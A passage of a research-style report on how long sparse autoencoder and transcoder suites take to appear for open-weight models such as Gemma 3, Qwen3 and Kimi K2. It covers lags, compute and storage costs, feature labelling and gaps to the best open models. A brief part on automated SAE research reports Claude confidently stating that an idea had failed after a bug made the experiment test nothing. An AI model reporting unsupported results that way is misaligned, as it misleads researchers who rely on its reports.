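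Chanin's SAEs were probably public by 21 April 2025, because a post of that date on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, advertises Matryoshka SAEs. The set has one dictionary per layer, each with 32,768 latents, trained on 750 million tokens of a public text collection. DeepMind had trained most of the first Gemma Scope on 8 billion tokens. According to the post, the training settings for Chanin's SAEs "were not aggressively optimized". The wait for Gemma 3 1B was therefore probably about 40 days for a modest set of SAEs, and it was 282 days for the first release with transcoders.

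### Qwen-Scope: one release, two lags

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba was the second developer to publish a suite for its own models. Qwen (2026) announced Qwen-Scope on X on 30 April 2026, and GMT8 Press (2026) reported the release of the weights the same day. The preprint, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), followed on 12 May.

The suite covers three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B) and four Qwen3.5 models (2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B). The two A3B models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP sublayer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The 30B-A3B model has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion on any one token. Neither Gemma Scope nor Llama Scope had covered a model of this kind.

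The Qwen team trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. The Qwen3 models have 28, 36 and 48 layers and the Qwen3.5 models 24, 32, 64 and 40, which makes 272. With two dictionaries per layer, the suite holds

272 × 2 = 544 dictionaries

which the team counts as "14 groups", two for each model. All are TopK SAEs with K set to 50 or 100. They contain about 37 million latents, more than the first Gemma Scope, though each layer is described twice over. Alibaba Cloud gives the amount of training text as half a billion tokens, sampled from the models' own pretraining data. That is a sixteenth of what DeepMind used for most of Gemma Scope.

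Qwen-Scope has no transcoders and no SAEs for the attention or MLP outputs, so users can't trace a computation through an MLP or a set of experts. The SAEs for Qwen3.5 27B come from the instruction-tuned model and all the others come from base models, so no model has SAEs for both versions. For the mixture-of-experts models, the dictionary with K = 50 has about 32,000 latents and the one with K = 100 has about 128,000. If their results differ, users can't tell whether width or sparsity is responsible.

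Alibaba had released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025, and the four Qwen3.5 models in late February and early March 2026. The lag was therefore about a year for Qwen3 and about two months for Qwen3.5. As with Goodfire's two Llama SAEs, the newer models have the shorter lag because the tools for both generations came out on the same day, so the difference doesn't show that Alibaba got faster. The lag between the next Qwen generation and its own suite would be a better test.

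Outsiders had already made transcoders for some of the Qwen3 models. Neuronpedia lists transcoders by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, made for the circuit-tracer software, which graphs how latents influence one another on a given prompt. The list doesn't date them, but a Neuronpedia post of 12 November 2025 described graphs for Qwen3 4B as an existing feature. Such graphs need a transcoder in every layer, so Qwen3 4B, which Qwen-Scope leaves out, had a full set within 200 days of its release, and possibly much sooner.

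A second set of dictionaries for Qwen3 1.7B also covers attention. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced on 21 April 2026 that Neuronpedia could draw graphs with these dictionaries, which come from OpenMOSS, the Fudan group behind Llama Scope. They combine transcoders for the MLPs with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a sparse replacement for the attention sublayers. Tracing with transcoders alone leaves the attention pattern unexplained, but with Lorsa a user can look up which pairs of latents, one at each position, made the model attend from the first position to the second. The wait was just under a year, nine days shorter than for Alibaba's own SAEs.

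Adam Karvonen's SAEs for Qwen3 cover only one middle layer each of the 1.7B, 8B, 14B and 32B models, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026). Neuronpedia began hosting them on 17 May 2026, the date of that post, but they may have been released earlier, so the lag was at most about thirteen months.

### DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss and Olmo 3: partial coverage

The largest model with any public dictionary in this period was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. Later that year, Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presented two SAEs for R1, which Goodfire described as the first public ones for a true reasoning model or for any model of that size. The post gives no day or month, but it cites circuit-tracing work that Anthropic published on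 27 March, so the lag was at least 66 days.

Goodfire trained two SAEs for R1, one on a general set of reasoning problems and the other on mathematics. Two are too few to cover the model's dozens of layers. Because few independent researchers can run R1, the company also uploaded databases of the text that most strongly activates each latent, which people can search without running the model.

Goodfire's first experiments suggest that methods developed on ordinary chat models needed adjusting for R1. Steering, which means changing a latent's value while the model writes, usually works from the first token of a reply. With R1 it failed until the model had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". Over 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire guesses that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. Steering some latents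 too strongly also made R1 return to its original behaviour before it became incoherent. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically, but both would be hard to find without a dictionary for R1.

OpenMOSS made SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a much smaller model than R1 that DeepSeek created by training Llama 3.1 8B on R1's outputs. Neuronpedia lists the SAEs as Llama Scope R1 but gives no date.

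SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025, were public within 37 days. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page lists them under September 2025 and credits Andy Arditi, and the files were last updated on Hugging Face on 11 September. Each SAE reads the residual stream and has about 131,000 latents. The set appears to skip layers. Arditi's SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B cover every fourth layer from 3 to 27, and the layers known to be covered for gpt-oss-20b (3, 11, 15 and 23) fit the same spacing. Researchers can use the SAEs to follow how a concept develops through the model, with gaps, but they are not a full suite.

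Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, had fewer dictionaries and a longer wait. Neuronpedia added an SAE by Bartosz Cywiński for layer 32 of the 32B model on 17 May 2026, about six months after the release. Chanin's SAEs for the 7B model had appeared by 9 June. Decode Research's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library* offers three of these for download, at layers 4, 16 and 28, but Neuronpedia hosts only the one for layer 16.

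### Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8: suites by individuals

DeepMind has not announced a Gemma Scope suite for Gemma 4, which Google released in spring 2026. Google's documentation lists suites only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Individuals have released some sparse autoencoders or transcoders for Gemma 4.

*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, a post by Lin and Chanin (2026) dated 9 June, lists SAEs for one layer each of Gemma 4 31B, E4B and E2B. Neuronpedia's *gemma-4-31b* page credits them to Chanin. The post also lists single-layer SAEs by Chanin for Qwen3.5 0.8B and 4B, which Qwen-Scope doesn't cover.

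Two other people published full sets of SAEs. Viv Shaw's *gemma-loupe* (2026) has SAEs for all 35 layers that process text in Gemma 4 E2B, with 49,152 latents each, trained on a billion tokens of English web text. The model also accepts images and sound, but Shaw did not train the SAEs on either. In *60 Layers of Interpretability*, Kruger released SAEs for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, with 43,008 latents each. Neither Shaw nor Kruger gives a date that would let us calculate the lag.

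Kruger's full suite contains about 2.6 million latents, but only 3,000 of them, 50 from each layer, have labels. Two language models wrote the labels from examples of text that activated each latent. Kruger then tested the labels on examples the models had not seen and reports that only 35.8% passed. The announcement gives neither the number of training tokens nor any measure of reconstruction error, so users have to measure the dictionaries' fit themselves.

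SAEs trained on a base model may also be useless for its chat version. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, Andrew Tawfeek (2026) tested Chanin's SAEs for the base version of Gemma 4 E4B on activations from the chat version. Tawfeek measured the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. On ordinary text, Tawfeek reports −1,008 at layer 7, −268 at layer 21 and −69 at layer 35. The squared error at layer 7 was therefore about a thousand times the variance of the activations.

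Tawfeek repaired the same SAEs by training them further on about 25 million tokens, 2.5% of the original training, which raised the share to between 0.81 and 0.87. DeepMind had used the same shortcut for Gemma 3. Tawfeek's result covers only three layers of one model, but it is a good reason not to count a base-model suite as covering the chat version.

Qwen3.8 27B is the newest model with a full set. The undated *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has SAEs for all 64 layers, trained on 110 million tokens of programming text. Its maker wanted to speed up the model with a small draft model, which predicts the next few tokens for the large model to accept or reject together. The SAEs helped to choose which information the draft model should receive. Removing the thousand latents most specific to code reduced the number of accepted predictions by 18.3%, while removing random latents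 made almost no difference.

Further training on code made the dictionaries worse at other text. The set includes earlier versions, saved after 50 million tokens, and the maker notes that these do better on the model's written reasoning than the finished ones. Counted strictly by layers, the suite is as complete as Qwen-Scope's for Qwen3.5 27B, but far fewer researchers could use it.

### The lags side by side

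In the table, "SAEs, all layers" means SAEs on the residual stream only, unless otherwise noted. A lag marked "at most" ends on the earliest date when the files were certainly public.

| Model and release date | Publisher of the tools | Coverage | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Goodfire (outsider) | two SAEs | at least 66 days |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 20 January 2025 | OpenMOSS (outsider) | SAEs, number of layers unclear | undated |
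| Gemma 3 1B, 12 March 2025 | Chanin (outsider) | SAEs, all layers or all but the last | probably at most 40 days |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, 12 March 2025 | Google DeepMind (developer) | SAEs at three sites and transcoders, all layers | 282 days |
| Gemma 3 270M, 14 August 2025 | Google DeepMind (developer) | SAEs at three sites and transcoders, all layers | 127 days |
| Qwen3 4B, end of April 2025 | Hanna and Piotrowski (outsiders) | transcoders, all layers | at most 200 days |
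| Qwen3 1.7B, end of April 2025 | OpenMOSS (outsider) | transcoders and attention dictionaries, all layers | at most a year |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B, end of April 2025 | Alibaba (developer) | SAEs, all layers | about a year |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 14B and 32B, end of April 2025 | Karvonen (outsider) | SAEs, one layer hosted | at most 13 months |
| gpt-oss-20b, 5 August 2025 | Arditi (outsider) | SAEs, apparently every fourth layer | at most 37 days |
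| Olmo 3 32B, November 2025 | Cywiński (outsider) | SAE, one layer hosted | at most 6 months |
| Olmo 3 7B, November 2025 | Chanin (outsider) | SAEs, three layers | at most 7 months |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B, February and March 2026 | Alibaba (developer) | SAEs, all layers | about 2 months |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 4B, early 2026 | Chanin (outsider) | SAEs, one layer hosted | about 3 months |
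| Gemma 4 E4B, spring 2026 | Chanin (outsider) | SAEs, three layers | public by June 2026 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, spring 2026 | Shaw (outsider) | SAEs, all text layers | undated |
| Gemma 4 31B, spring 2026 | Kruger (outsider) | SAEs, all layers | undated |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 2026 | an individual (outsider) | SAEs, all layers, code only | undated |

The shortest lags in the table mostly belong to small sets, so a fairer comparison sets the same coverage and time limit for every model. Of the six models in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families with at least one public dictionary, three had SAEs for every layer within 100 days of release, or four if EleutherAI's first set for Llama 3 8B is complete.

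Of the 26 models in the table above, four (all Qwen3.5) certainly had SAEs or transcoders for every layer within 100 days. Another nine might have: Gemma 3 1B, the R1 distillation, Gemma 4 E2B and 31B, Qwen3.8 27B, and up to four Qwen3 models with transcoders by Hanna and Piotrowski. If all nine did, the share would be 13 out of 26, or one half, which only equals the lowest figure for 2024. The count therefore offers no evidence that the wait got shorter, and only weak evidence that it got longer, since the earlier group has six models.

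Both counts leave out models with no dictionaries, and such models are still being released. In late November 2026, Neuronpedia's list of models included Qwen3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but its list of releases had no SAEs or transcoders for either. The site's blog had announced no new suite since September, and its October and November posts covered other ways of interpreting a model, such as labelling individual neurons. Neuronpedia is incomplete, though. It doesn't list the sets by Shaw and Kruger or the one for Qwen3.8, and similar uploads could easily have gone unnoticed.

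The trend is clearer for transcoders, which have generally taken longer to appear for newer models. Gemma 2 2B had a full set on the day it came out, and Llama 3.1 8B had one within 96 days. Gemma 3's took 282 days, and Qwen3 4B's took fewer than 200. Neuronpedia's list and Google's documentation show no transcoders for Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5. By early December 2026, Qwen3.5 had been out for about nine months, as long as Gemma 3's transcoders took to appear. A lack of software doesn't explain the absence, because circuit-tracer has worked with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library since January 2026. Meanwhile, by November 2025 Neuronpedia was offering a second set for Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer transcoders trained by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

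## What takes the time between a model's release and its suite?

Computing probably accounts for only a small part of the longer waits. A group with enough chips can collect a model's activations overnight, train a dictionary in about a day, and train hundreds of dictionaries at the same time. Writing software for a new model, finding good settings and, above all, deciding to start seem to take longer. But no publisher has released a dated project timeline, so outsiders can't tell how much of a lag such as Gemma 3's 282 days went to each step.

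Researchers build every suite in much the same order. They run the model over billions of tokens, store or stream the activations, train dictionaries for each layer and site at several sparsity levels, test them, label the latents and upload the files.

### Collecting the activations

A few billion tokens of text fit on an ordinary disk. Their activations don't, because the model turns every token into thousands of numbers at every site. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers per token in its residual stream, and Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in 4 bytes. For 8 billion tokens, one site in one layer needs

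8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes ≈ 104 TiB

A tebibyte (TiB) is 2⁴⁰ bytes, about 10% more than a terabyte, and 1,024 of them make a pebibyte (PiB). The 9B model has three sites in each of 42 layers, so it needs 126 × 104 TiB, or 12.8 PiB. The 2B model, which has shorter vectors and fewer layers, adds 5.1 PiB, bringing the sum for the two models to 17.9 PiB. Lieberum and colleagues give about 17 PiB. They round the figure for one site and layer down to 100 TiB, which would give 17.2 PiB, so rounding probably explains most of the difference. Their full total was about 20 PiB because they trained some dictionaries on 16 billion tokens, covered part of the 27B model and kept a reserve.

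In ordinary petabytes that is about 22.5, or about a fifth of the 110 petabytes that McDougall and colleagues stored for Gemma Scope 2.

A group can avoid most of this storage by running the model during training and discarding each activation after use. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes such a set-up for the base version of Qwen3 8B. The software records the input and output of the MLP at all 36 layers and keeps at most 512 randomly chosen tokens from each text. It mixes these in a buffer of 163,840 tokens so that each training batch contains tokens from many texts. At 2 bytes per number, the buffer takes about 97 gigabytes. Storing the vectors for all 3.2 billion training tokens would have taken about 1.9 petabytes.

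The drawback is that every new training run has to run the language model again. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually cost them less than a tenth as much as regenerating them, though they note that the figures depend on the model and the hardware. Storing activations also let them change the sparsity setting and retrain at any time. They would have preferred to generate activations as needed if disk space had been short or if they had known the exact settings in advance. A group that copies a published recipe knows its settings in advance, so it may not need petabytes of disk.

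Disks also have to be fast, since training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second. DeepMind's team built servers that read each stretch of data once and passed it to several training jobs, so the SAEs for all the sparsity settings at a site could share each read.

### Training, tuning and testing

Lieberum and colleagues report that eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors, needed 45 milliseconds to train a dictionary of 131,072 latents on a batch of 4,096 activations. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take

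8 × 10⁹ / 4,096 × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds

or about a day. Gemma 2 9B has 126 combinations of layer and site, and Gemma Scope offers about five sparsity settings for each. One group of eight chips would need about 630 days to train all the dictionaries of this width. But no dictionary has to wait for another, so 100 such groups could finish in under a week.

The total cost is still large. Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. GPT-3 needed about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that would take one H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, roughly 35,000 hours at half its peak speed. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 to $3 an hour would cost about $70,000 to $105,000, before any storage or salaries. Most university groups would struggle to afford that, though Google easily can.

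Simpler sets take far less computing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B in about 140 GPU-hours on the H200, a newer Nvidia chip, which is about six days on a single GPU. Researchers outside Google waited 282 days for DeepMind's transcoders for the same model, so a lack of computing can't be the whole reason nobody published a simpler set first.

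Finding good settings can take more compute than the final runs. The same project spent about 300 H200-hours on training runs and sweeps at a single layer of Gemma 3 4B, and another 225 to 350 on sweeps for JumpReLU transcoders. Its tests took roughly 230 more H200-hours, several thousand hours on CPUs, and at least 50,000 queries to Claude, Anthropic's language model, as a judge. A publisher could test much less. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary on billions of tokens but used about 2 million (2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens) for their basic measurements.

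GPU time also varies widely between recipes. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 hours on A100 GPUs for one single-layer SAE on Qwen3 1.7B, but 352 hours for one on Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B. Both SAEs were trained on the same text and had 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. Model size can't explain the threefold difference, because Qwen2.5-Math is the smaller model. At 116 hours per layer, SAEs for all 28 layers of Qwen3 1.7B would take about 3,200 GPU-hours. That is over twenty times the figure for the Gemma 3 4B transcoders, although the chips differ and the amount of text may too.

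### Dictionaries that span several layers

The compute needed to train ordinary SAEs and transcoders for every layer grows in proportion to the number of layers. It grows faster for cross-layer transcoders, which need L(L + 1)/2 decoders for a model with L layers. Gemma 3 27B has 2.4 times as many layers as Gemma 3 1B (62 versus 26), but needs 5.6 times as many decoders. Each decoder is also larger for the 27B model, because its activation vectors have more dimensions.

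McDougall and colleagues note that in a naive implementation of cross-layer transcoders, both the arithmetic and the number of parameters grow with the square of the number of layers. They reduced the arithmetic with sparse kernels, which skip inactive latents. Their transcoders have hundreds of thousands of latents and L0 targets of 50 or 150, so nearly all the multiplications were unnecessary. The arithmetic then grew roughly linearly with the number of layers. The parameters still had to fit in memory, so the team split the decoders across many chips.

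Even so, these dictionaries still took a lot of compute to train, and the team built them from finished single-layer ones. Starting with the earliest layer, they picked some of each dictionary's most general latents and excluded similar latents in later layers to avoid including the same concept several times. They then trained the combined dictionary, allowing many active latents at first and lowering the target number over 50,000 steps.

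This saved time overall because single-layer dictionaries train faster and are easier to run in parallel, but no cross-layer dictionary could start until the single-layer ones had finished. DeepMind released everything on one day in December 2025 and has not said when each part was finished. If the single-layer dictionaries were ready much earlier, users waited for them partly because of the cross-layer ones, and a staged release would have shortened the lag.

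### Kimi K2 Thinking: six hours of computing

A much larger model is a better test of whether computing is the bottleneck. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K2 Thinking with 44.9 acheivement on HLE* (2025). The model is a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the download size as 594 gigabytes.

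Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations from one layer of this model for 3 billion tokens and trained an SAE on them. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a useful SAE on a smaller model, but a model of this size needs billions because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions. A simple script running at 100 tokens a second would have taken about 347 days to process the 3 billion tokens.

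Goodfire instead modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, which runs a model at high speed for many users. To gain speed, SGLang joins unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into pieces, so Goodfire had to write code to trace each activation back to its text and position. The model was also too large for one GPU, so it ran on eight, each of which computed part of every result. Goodfire read the residual stream just after the GPUs combined their parts. Moving the activations to disk could have stalled the model, so the software first copied them to spare GPU memory, and separate processes then moved them to disk.

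One thing made the job easier. The texts already existed, so the model could process many tokens at once instead of writing new ones one at a time. A node of eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens a second while recording. Ten nodes therefore needed

3 × 10⁹ / (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds

or about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken close to a week on the same hardware. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so recording the residual stream at all of them would fill about 2 petabytes, less than a tenth of what DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope.

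The index of Goodfire's blog dates the post to 25 February 2026, 111 days after the model's release. The SAE existed earlier, since Goodfire's Mark Bissell demonstrated it live in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast recorded for the company's funding announcement on 5 February. While Kimi looked for a bug in some code, Bissell increased the strength of a latent for Gen Z slang. The model began using slang in both its written reasoning and its answers, but continued to use its tools. Bissell calls the model Kimi K2, though its written reasoning suggests that it was the Thinking version.

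That puts the demonstration no more than 91 days after Kimi's release, but there is still no download. Goodfire's Hugging Face page lists six models, none of them for Kimi. Even a published SAE would not be a suite if it covered only one layer.

Six hours is about 0.2% of 111 days, so collecting activations took very little of the time for a company with 80 GPUs. The post leaves out how long the software took to write, how long the SAE took to train, and when the project began, so we can't tell what took up the rest. Once Goodfire had a working SAE, however, other researchers were kept waiting only by its decision not to publish the weights. Goodfire had published SAE weights for DeepSeek R1, another very large model for which it had to use its own inference software. The files for one of the R1 SAEs date from 21 April 2025 at the latest. If they were public by then, they appeared between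 66 and 91 days after R1's release.

Independent researchers would need to rent at least eight GPUs just to run Kimi, and the cost could easily stop them from starting a suite.

### Early access, staff and new designs

A developer can start work on a suite before releasing the model, as DeepMind did with Gemma 2 2B. DeepMind's János Kramár wrote a library, Mishax, that let the team adapt its existing code to the newest Gemma models. Lieberum and colleagues also thank a few users who tested the dictionaries before release.

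Early access makes a short lag possible but doesn't guarantee one. DeepMind also had early access to Gemma 3, but its suite took more than eight times as long as the one for Gemma 2 9B. The new suite was much larger, but the team appears to have been smaller. The first Gemma Scope paper has ten authors, several of whom led separate parts of the work, while the second has six. Callum McDougall led most of the second project, wrote the automated scoring of latents and led the release of the code and weights, while others did supporting work such as running evaluations. By then the team had also become less interested in developing new kinds of SAE. Staffing may have contributed to the delay, since adding chips does little to speed up a project that relies heavily on one person, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

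The second paper's title page is dated 16 September 2025, 94 days before the release. Its reference list includes a preprint from October 2025, so editing continued after the date on the title page. That date shows at most that a version of the paper existed in September, and it doesn't establish whether finished tools were waiting for approval.

An unfamiliar model design can also add work, because researchers have to find the right places to read activations and check that their software supports the design. This need not take long for a single layer. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model with a new design, on 5 August 2025. Goodfire's Hugging Face page includes an SAE for layer 15 of the model, with "Hackathon" in its name, that was last updated on 8 August, so someone had evidently trained it within three days. The page doesn't show how good the SAE was or whether it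 was already public on 8 August.

The delay also depends on the publishers' priorities. Alibaba and Goodfire each released tools for older and newer models on the same day. The delay was longer for the older models because the publishers had not got round to them sooner, not because those models needed more computing.

### Reusing base-model dictionaries for chat models

Developers usually release a base model and a chat model together, and training a suite for each would take twice the compute. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether one suite could serve both. They generated 1,024 replies with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then replaced its activations with reconstructions from SAEs trained on the base model. The chat model's prediction error rose almost as little as it did with SAEs trained on the chat model.

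The reconstructions looked less accurate than this suggests. A possible explanation, according to Lieberum and colleagues, is that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features and adds some chat features that matter little for predicting the next token. An SAE without those chat features would reconstruct the activations less accurately but would not harm the predictions much. Researchers studying chat behaviour might still need those features.

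For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public collections, had the Gemma 3 chat models answer them, and trained the base-model SAEs further on the resulting conversations. This was faster than starting from scratch, and it made the chat and base SAEs easier to compare because a latent in the chat SAE usually has a counterpart in the base one.

They don't report how much training this took. Andrew Tawfeek repaired three layers of the Gemma 4 E4B SAEs, which had failed completely on the chat model, using 2.5% of the original training. If that held more widely, adding a chat version would increase the training for a suite by only about 2.5%. The extra compute would then hardly explain why Qwen-Scope covers only one version of each model.

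### Labelling, and help from AI agents

A finished dictionary has thousands of numbered but unnamed latents. In the usual labelling method, software collects passages that strongly activate a latent and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. A model then tests that label by using it to predict which other passages activate the latent. Bissell said on the podcast that the methods for training ordinary SAEs were well established and that much of the "magic" was in the labelling.

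Publishers can release a suite before labelling its features, as DeepMind did with Gemma 3 and Kruger did with Gemma 4 31B. Labelling therefore seldom lengthens the lag between a model's release and its suite, but it does delay when people can search the suite for a concept.

AI agents, which can run experiments as well as read examples, might do this work better or faster. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked 50 labels that EleutherAI's standard tool, Delphi, had produced for a Gemma Scope dictionary, and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others described the text that activated a latent even though the latent's main role was to influence the next word.

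Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could propose a label, write sentences to test it, change the latent's value and revise its answer. In one case it found that a latent responded to recorded evidence, not to videos in general. On the 27 latents they scored with every method, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%. Human experts averaged 67.6%, partly because short, simple labels score higher. One expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59% on one of the tests, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The scores may therefore understate the quality of the agent's labels, some of which Parkhamchuk and Payne found clearer.

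The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, which would come to between $6,400 and $28,000 for the 16,384 latents in the dictionary they studied. For the 25 million latents in the core of Gemma Scope, it would be about $10 million to $42 million, perhaps a hundred times or more the cost of the chips that trained them. At those prices an agent is useful for investigating selected latents but not for labelling a whole suite. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that might help select them. Some of its agents test competing explanations of a latent, and others write sets of prompts to search for latents worth explaining.

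Agents can also work on the training recipe. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* used artificial data with 16,000 known features, so each SAE could be checked against the right answers. Claude worked overnight, choosing ideas, running experiments and writing reports. It raised the SAE's F1 score, which measures how reliably latents fire when they should and only then, from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day and some human suggestions, the score reached 0.97. One of the improvements came from a 2010 paper that Claude found by itself.

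Those gains have not yet carried over to language models. Training an SAE on the artificial data takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, while properly testing a single change on a real model can cost over $1,000. One of Claude's best ideas seemed to fail on real models at its original setting. Claude also made a programming error that left one experiment testing nothing, then confidently reported that the idea had failed.

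In *You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025), Goodfire says it had been using agents in its research for several months and discusses where they did well and where they fell short. Agents that can write and debug software could plausibly shorten engineering-heavy jobs such as adapting SGLang to record activations. But nobody appears to have measured whether agents have shortened the time from a model's release to its suite, either by comparing similar projects or by recording the hours spent on each step.

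## How far behind the best open-weight models were the models with suites?

All four large suites covered models that were well behind the best open-weight model available. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, each suite's strongest fully covered model trailed by 7 to 16 points when the suite came out. Another open-weight model had reached the same score at least three and a half months earlier, and in one case fifteen months earlier. DeepSeek R1 was probably the best open-weight model available when its dictionaries appeared, but it had only two.

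### Measuring the gap in points and in time

The open frontier is the most capable open-weight model available on a given date. The frontier gap is the distance between that model and the best fully covered model in a suite, on the day the suite appears. "Fully covered" here means that every layer has an SAE. There are two ways to measure the distance:

score gap = frontier model's score − covered model's score

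time gap = suite's release date − date when an open-weight model first reached the covered model's score

The time gap has two parts. One is the release-to-suite lag. The other is the head start, meaning how long some open-weight model had already offered that score when the covered model came out:

time gap = head start + release-to-suite lag

Publishing a suite sooner shortens the lag, but it doesn't change how far the model was behind the best open-weight models at release. For example, Gemma 2 2B had a lag of zero, but it was weaker than Gemma 2 9B, which was itself some way from the frontier.

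The score gap can also widen suddenly when another company releases a better model, which the people training the dictionaries cannot control.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't cover the whole period from 2024 to 2026, because strong models soon get nearly everything right and their scores bunch together at the top. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that gets around this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A fitting procedure chooses all these numbers together so that the model's score on the benchmark comes out close to

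σ(α (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With a difficulty of 130 and an assumed slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 120 would get about 12% of the questions right. A model at 130 would get 50%, and one at 140 would get 88%. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests.

Epoch AI compares a gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight and a half months apart.

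Epoch AI's index scores only models with at least four benchmark results, so many open-weight models have no score. It also gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B the same score, although Gemma Scope covers every layer only for the base version. Base models tend to do worse on tests that require following instructions, so the weights that people study with Gemma Scope or Llama Scope are probably less capable than the scores below suggest.

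Epoch recalculates every score as new results arrive, so scores from different dates aren't comparable. The gaps below use its August 2026 scores unless noted.

### Gemma Scope 2, step by step

DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. The strongest model it covers is Gemma 3 27B, with a score of 131.05. The best open-weight model that day was DeepSeek V3.2, which had come out on 1 December and has a score of 146.64. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was close behind with 146.08. The score gap is

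146.64 − 131.05 = 15.59 points

The time gap starts with DeepSeek V3, the first open-weight model to score at least 131.05. It scores 133.03 and came out on 26 December 2024, 358 days before the suite. Microsoft's Phi-4 had come within 0.03 points of 131.05 two weeks earlier, so the gap is best given as about a year.

When Google released Gemma 3 27B on 12 March 2025, DeepSeek V3 had been out for 76 days. The wait for the suite added the rest:

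76 + 282 = 358 days

The score gap also grew between the release of Gemma 3 and the release of its suite. On the day Gemma 3 came out, the best open-weight model was DeepSeek R1, which scored 8.7 points higher. If DeepMind had released the suite after only 34 days, as it did for Gemma 2 9B, the score gap would have stayed at 8.7 points and the time gap would have been 110 days.

### The gaps for all four suites

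The table repeats the calculation for each suite. The time gap appears as head start plus lag.

| Suite and release date | Best fully covered model | Best open-weight model that day | Score gap when the model came out | Score gap when the suite came out | Time gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 31 July 2024 | Gemma 2 9B (119.35) | Llama 3.1 405B (128.99) | 6.0 | 9.6 | 71 + 34 = 105 |
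| Llama Scope, 27 October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (115.08) | Qwen2.5 72B (129.08) | 13.9 | 14.0 | 369 + 96 = 465 |
| Gemma Scope 2, 19 December 2025 | Gemma 3 27B (131.05) | DeepSeek V3.2 (146.64) | 8.7 | 15.6 | 76 + 282 = 358 |
| Qwen-Scope, 30 April 2026 | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (144.12) | Kimi K2.6 (151.41) | 4.3 | 7.3 | 215 + 64 = 279 |

The head starts count from the releases of Mixtral 8x22B (17 April 2024) for Gemma Scope, Stable Beluga 2 (20 July 2023) for Llama Scope, DeepSeek V3 for Gemma Scope 2, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 235B (25 July 2025) for Qwen-Scope. They are minimums, because an older model without a score may have matched the suite's model earlier. For example, Qwen1.5 72B came out in February 2024 and could have matched Gemma 2 9B before Mixtral 8x22B did.

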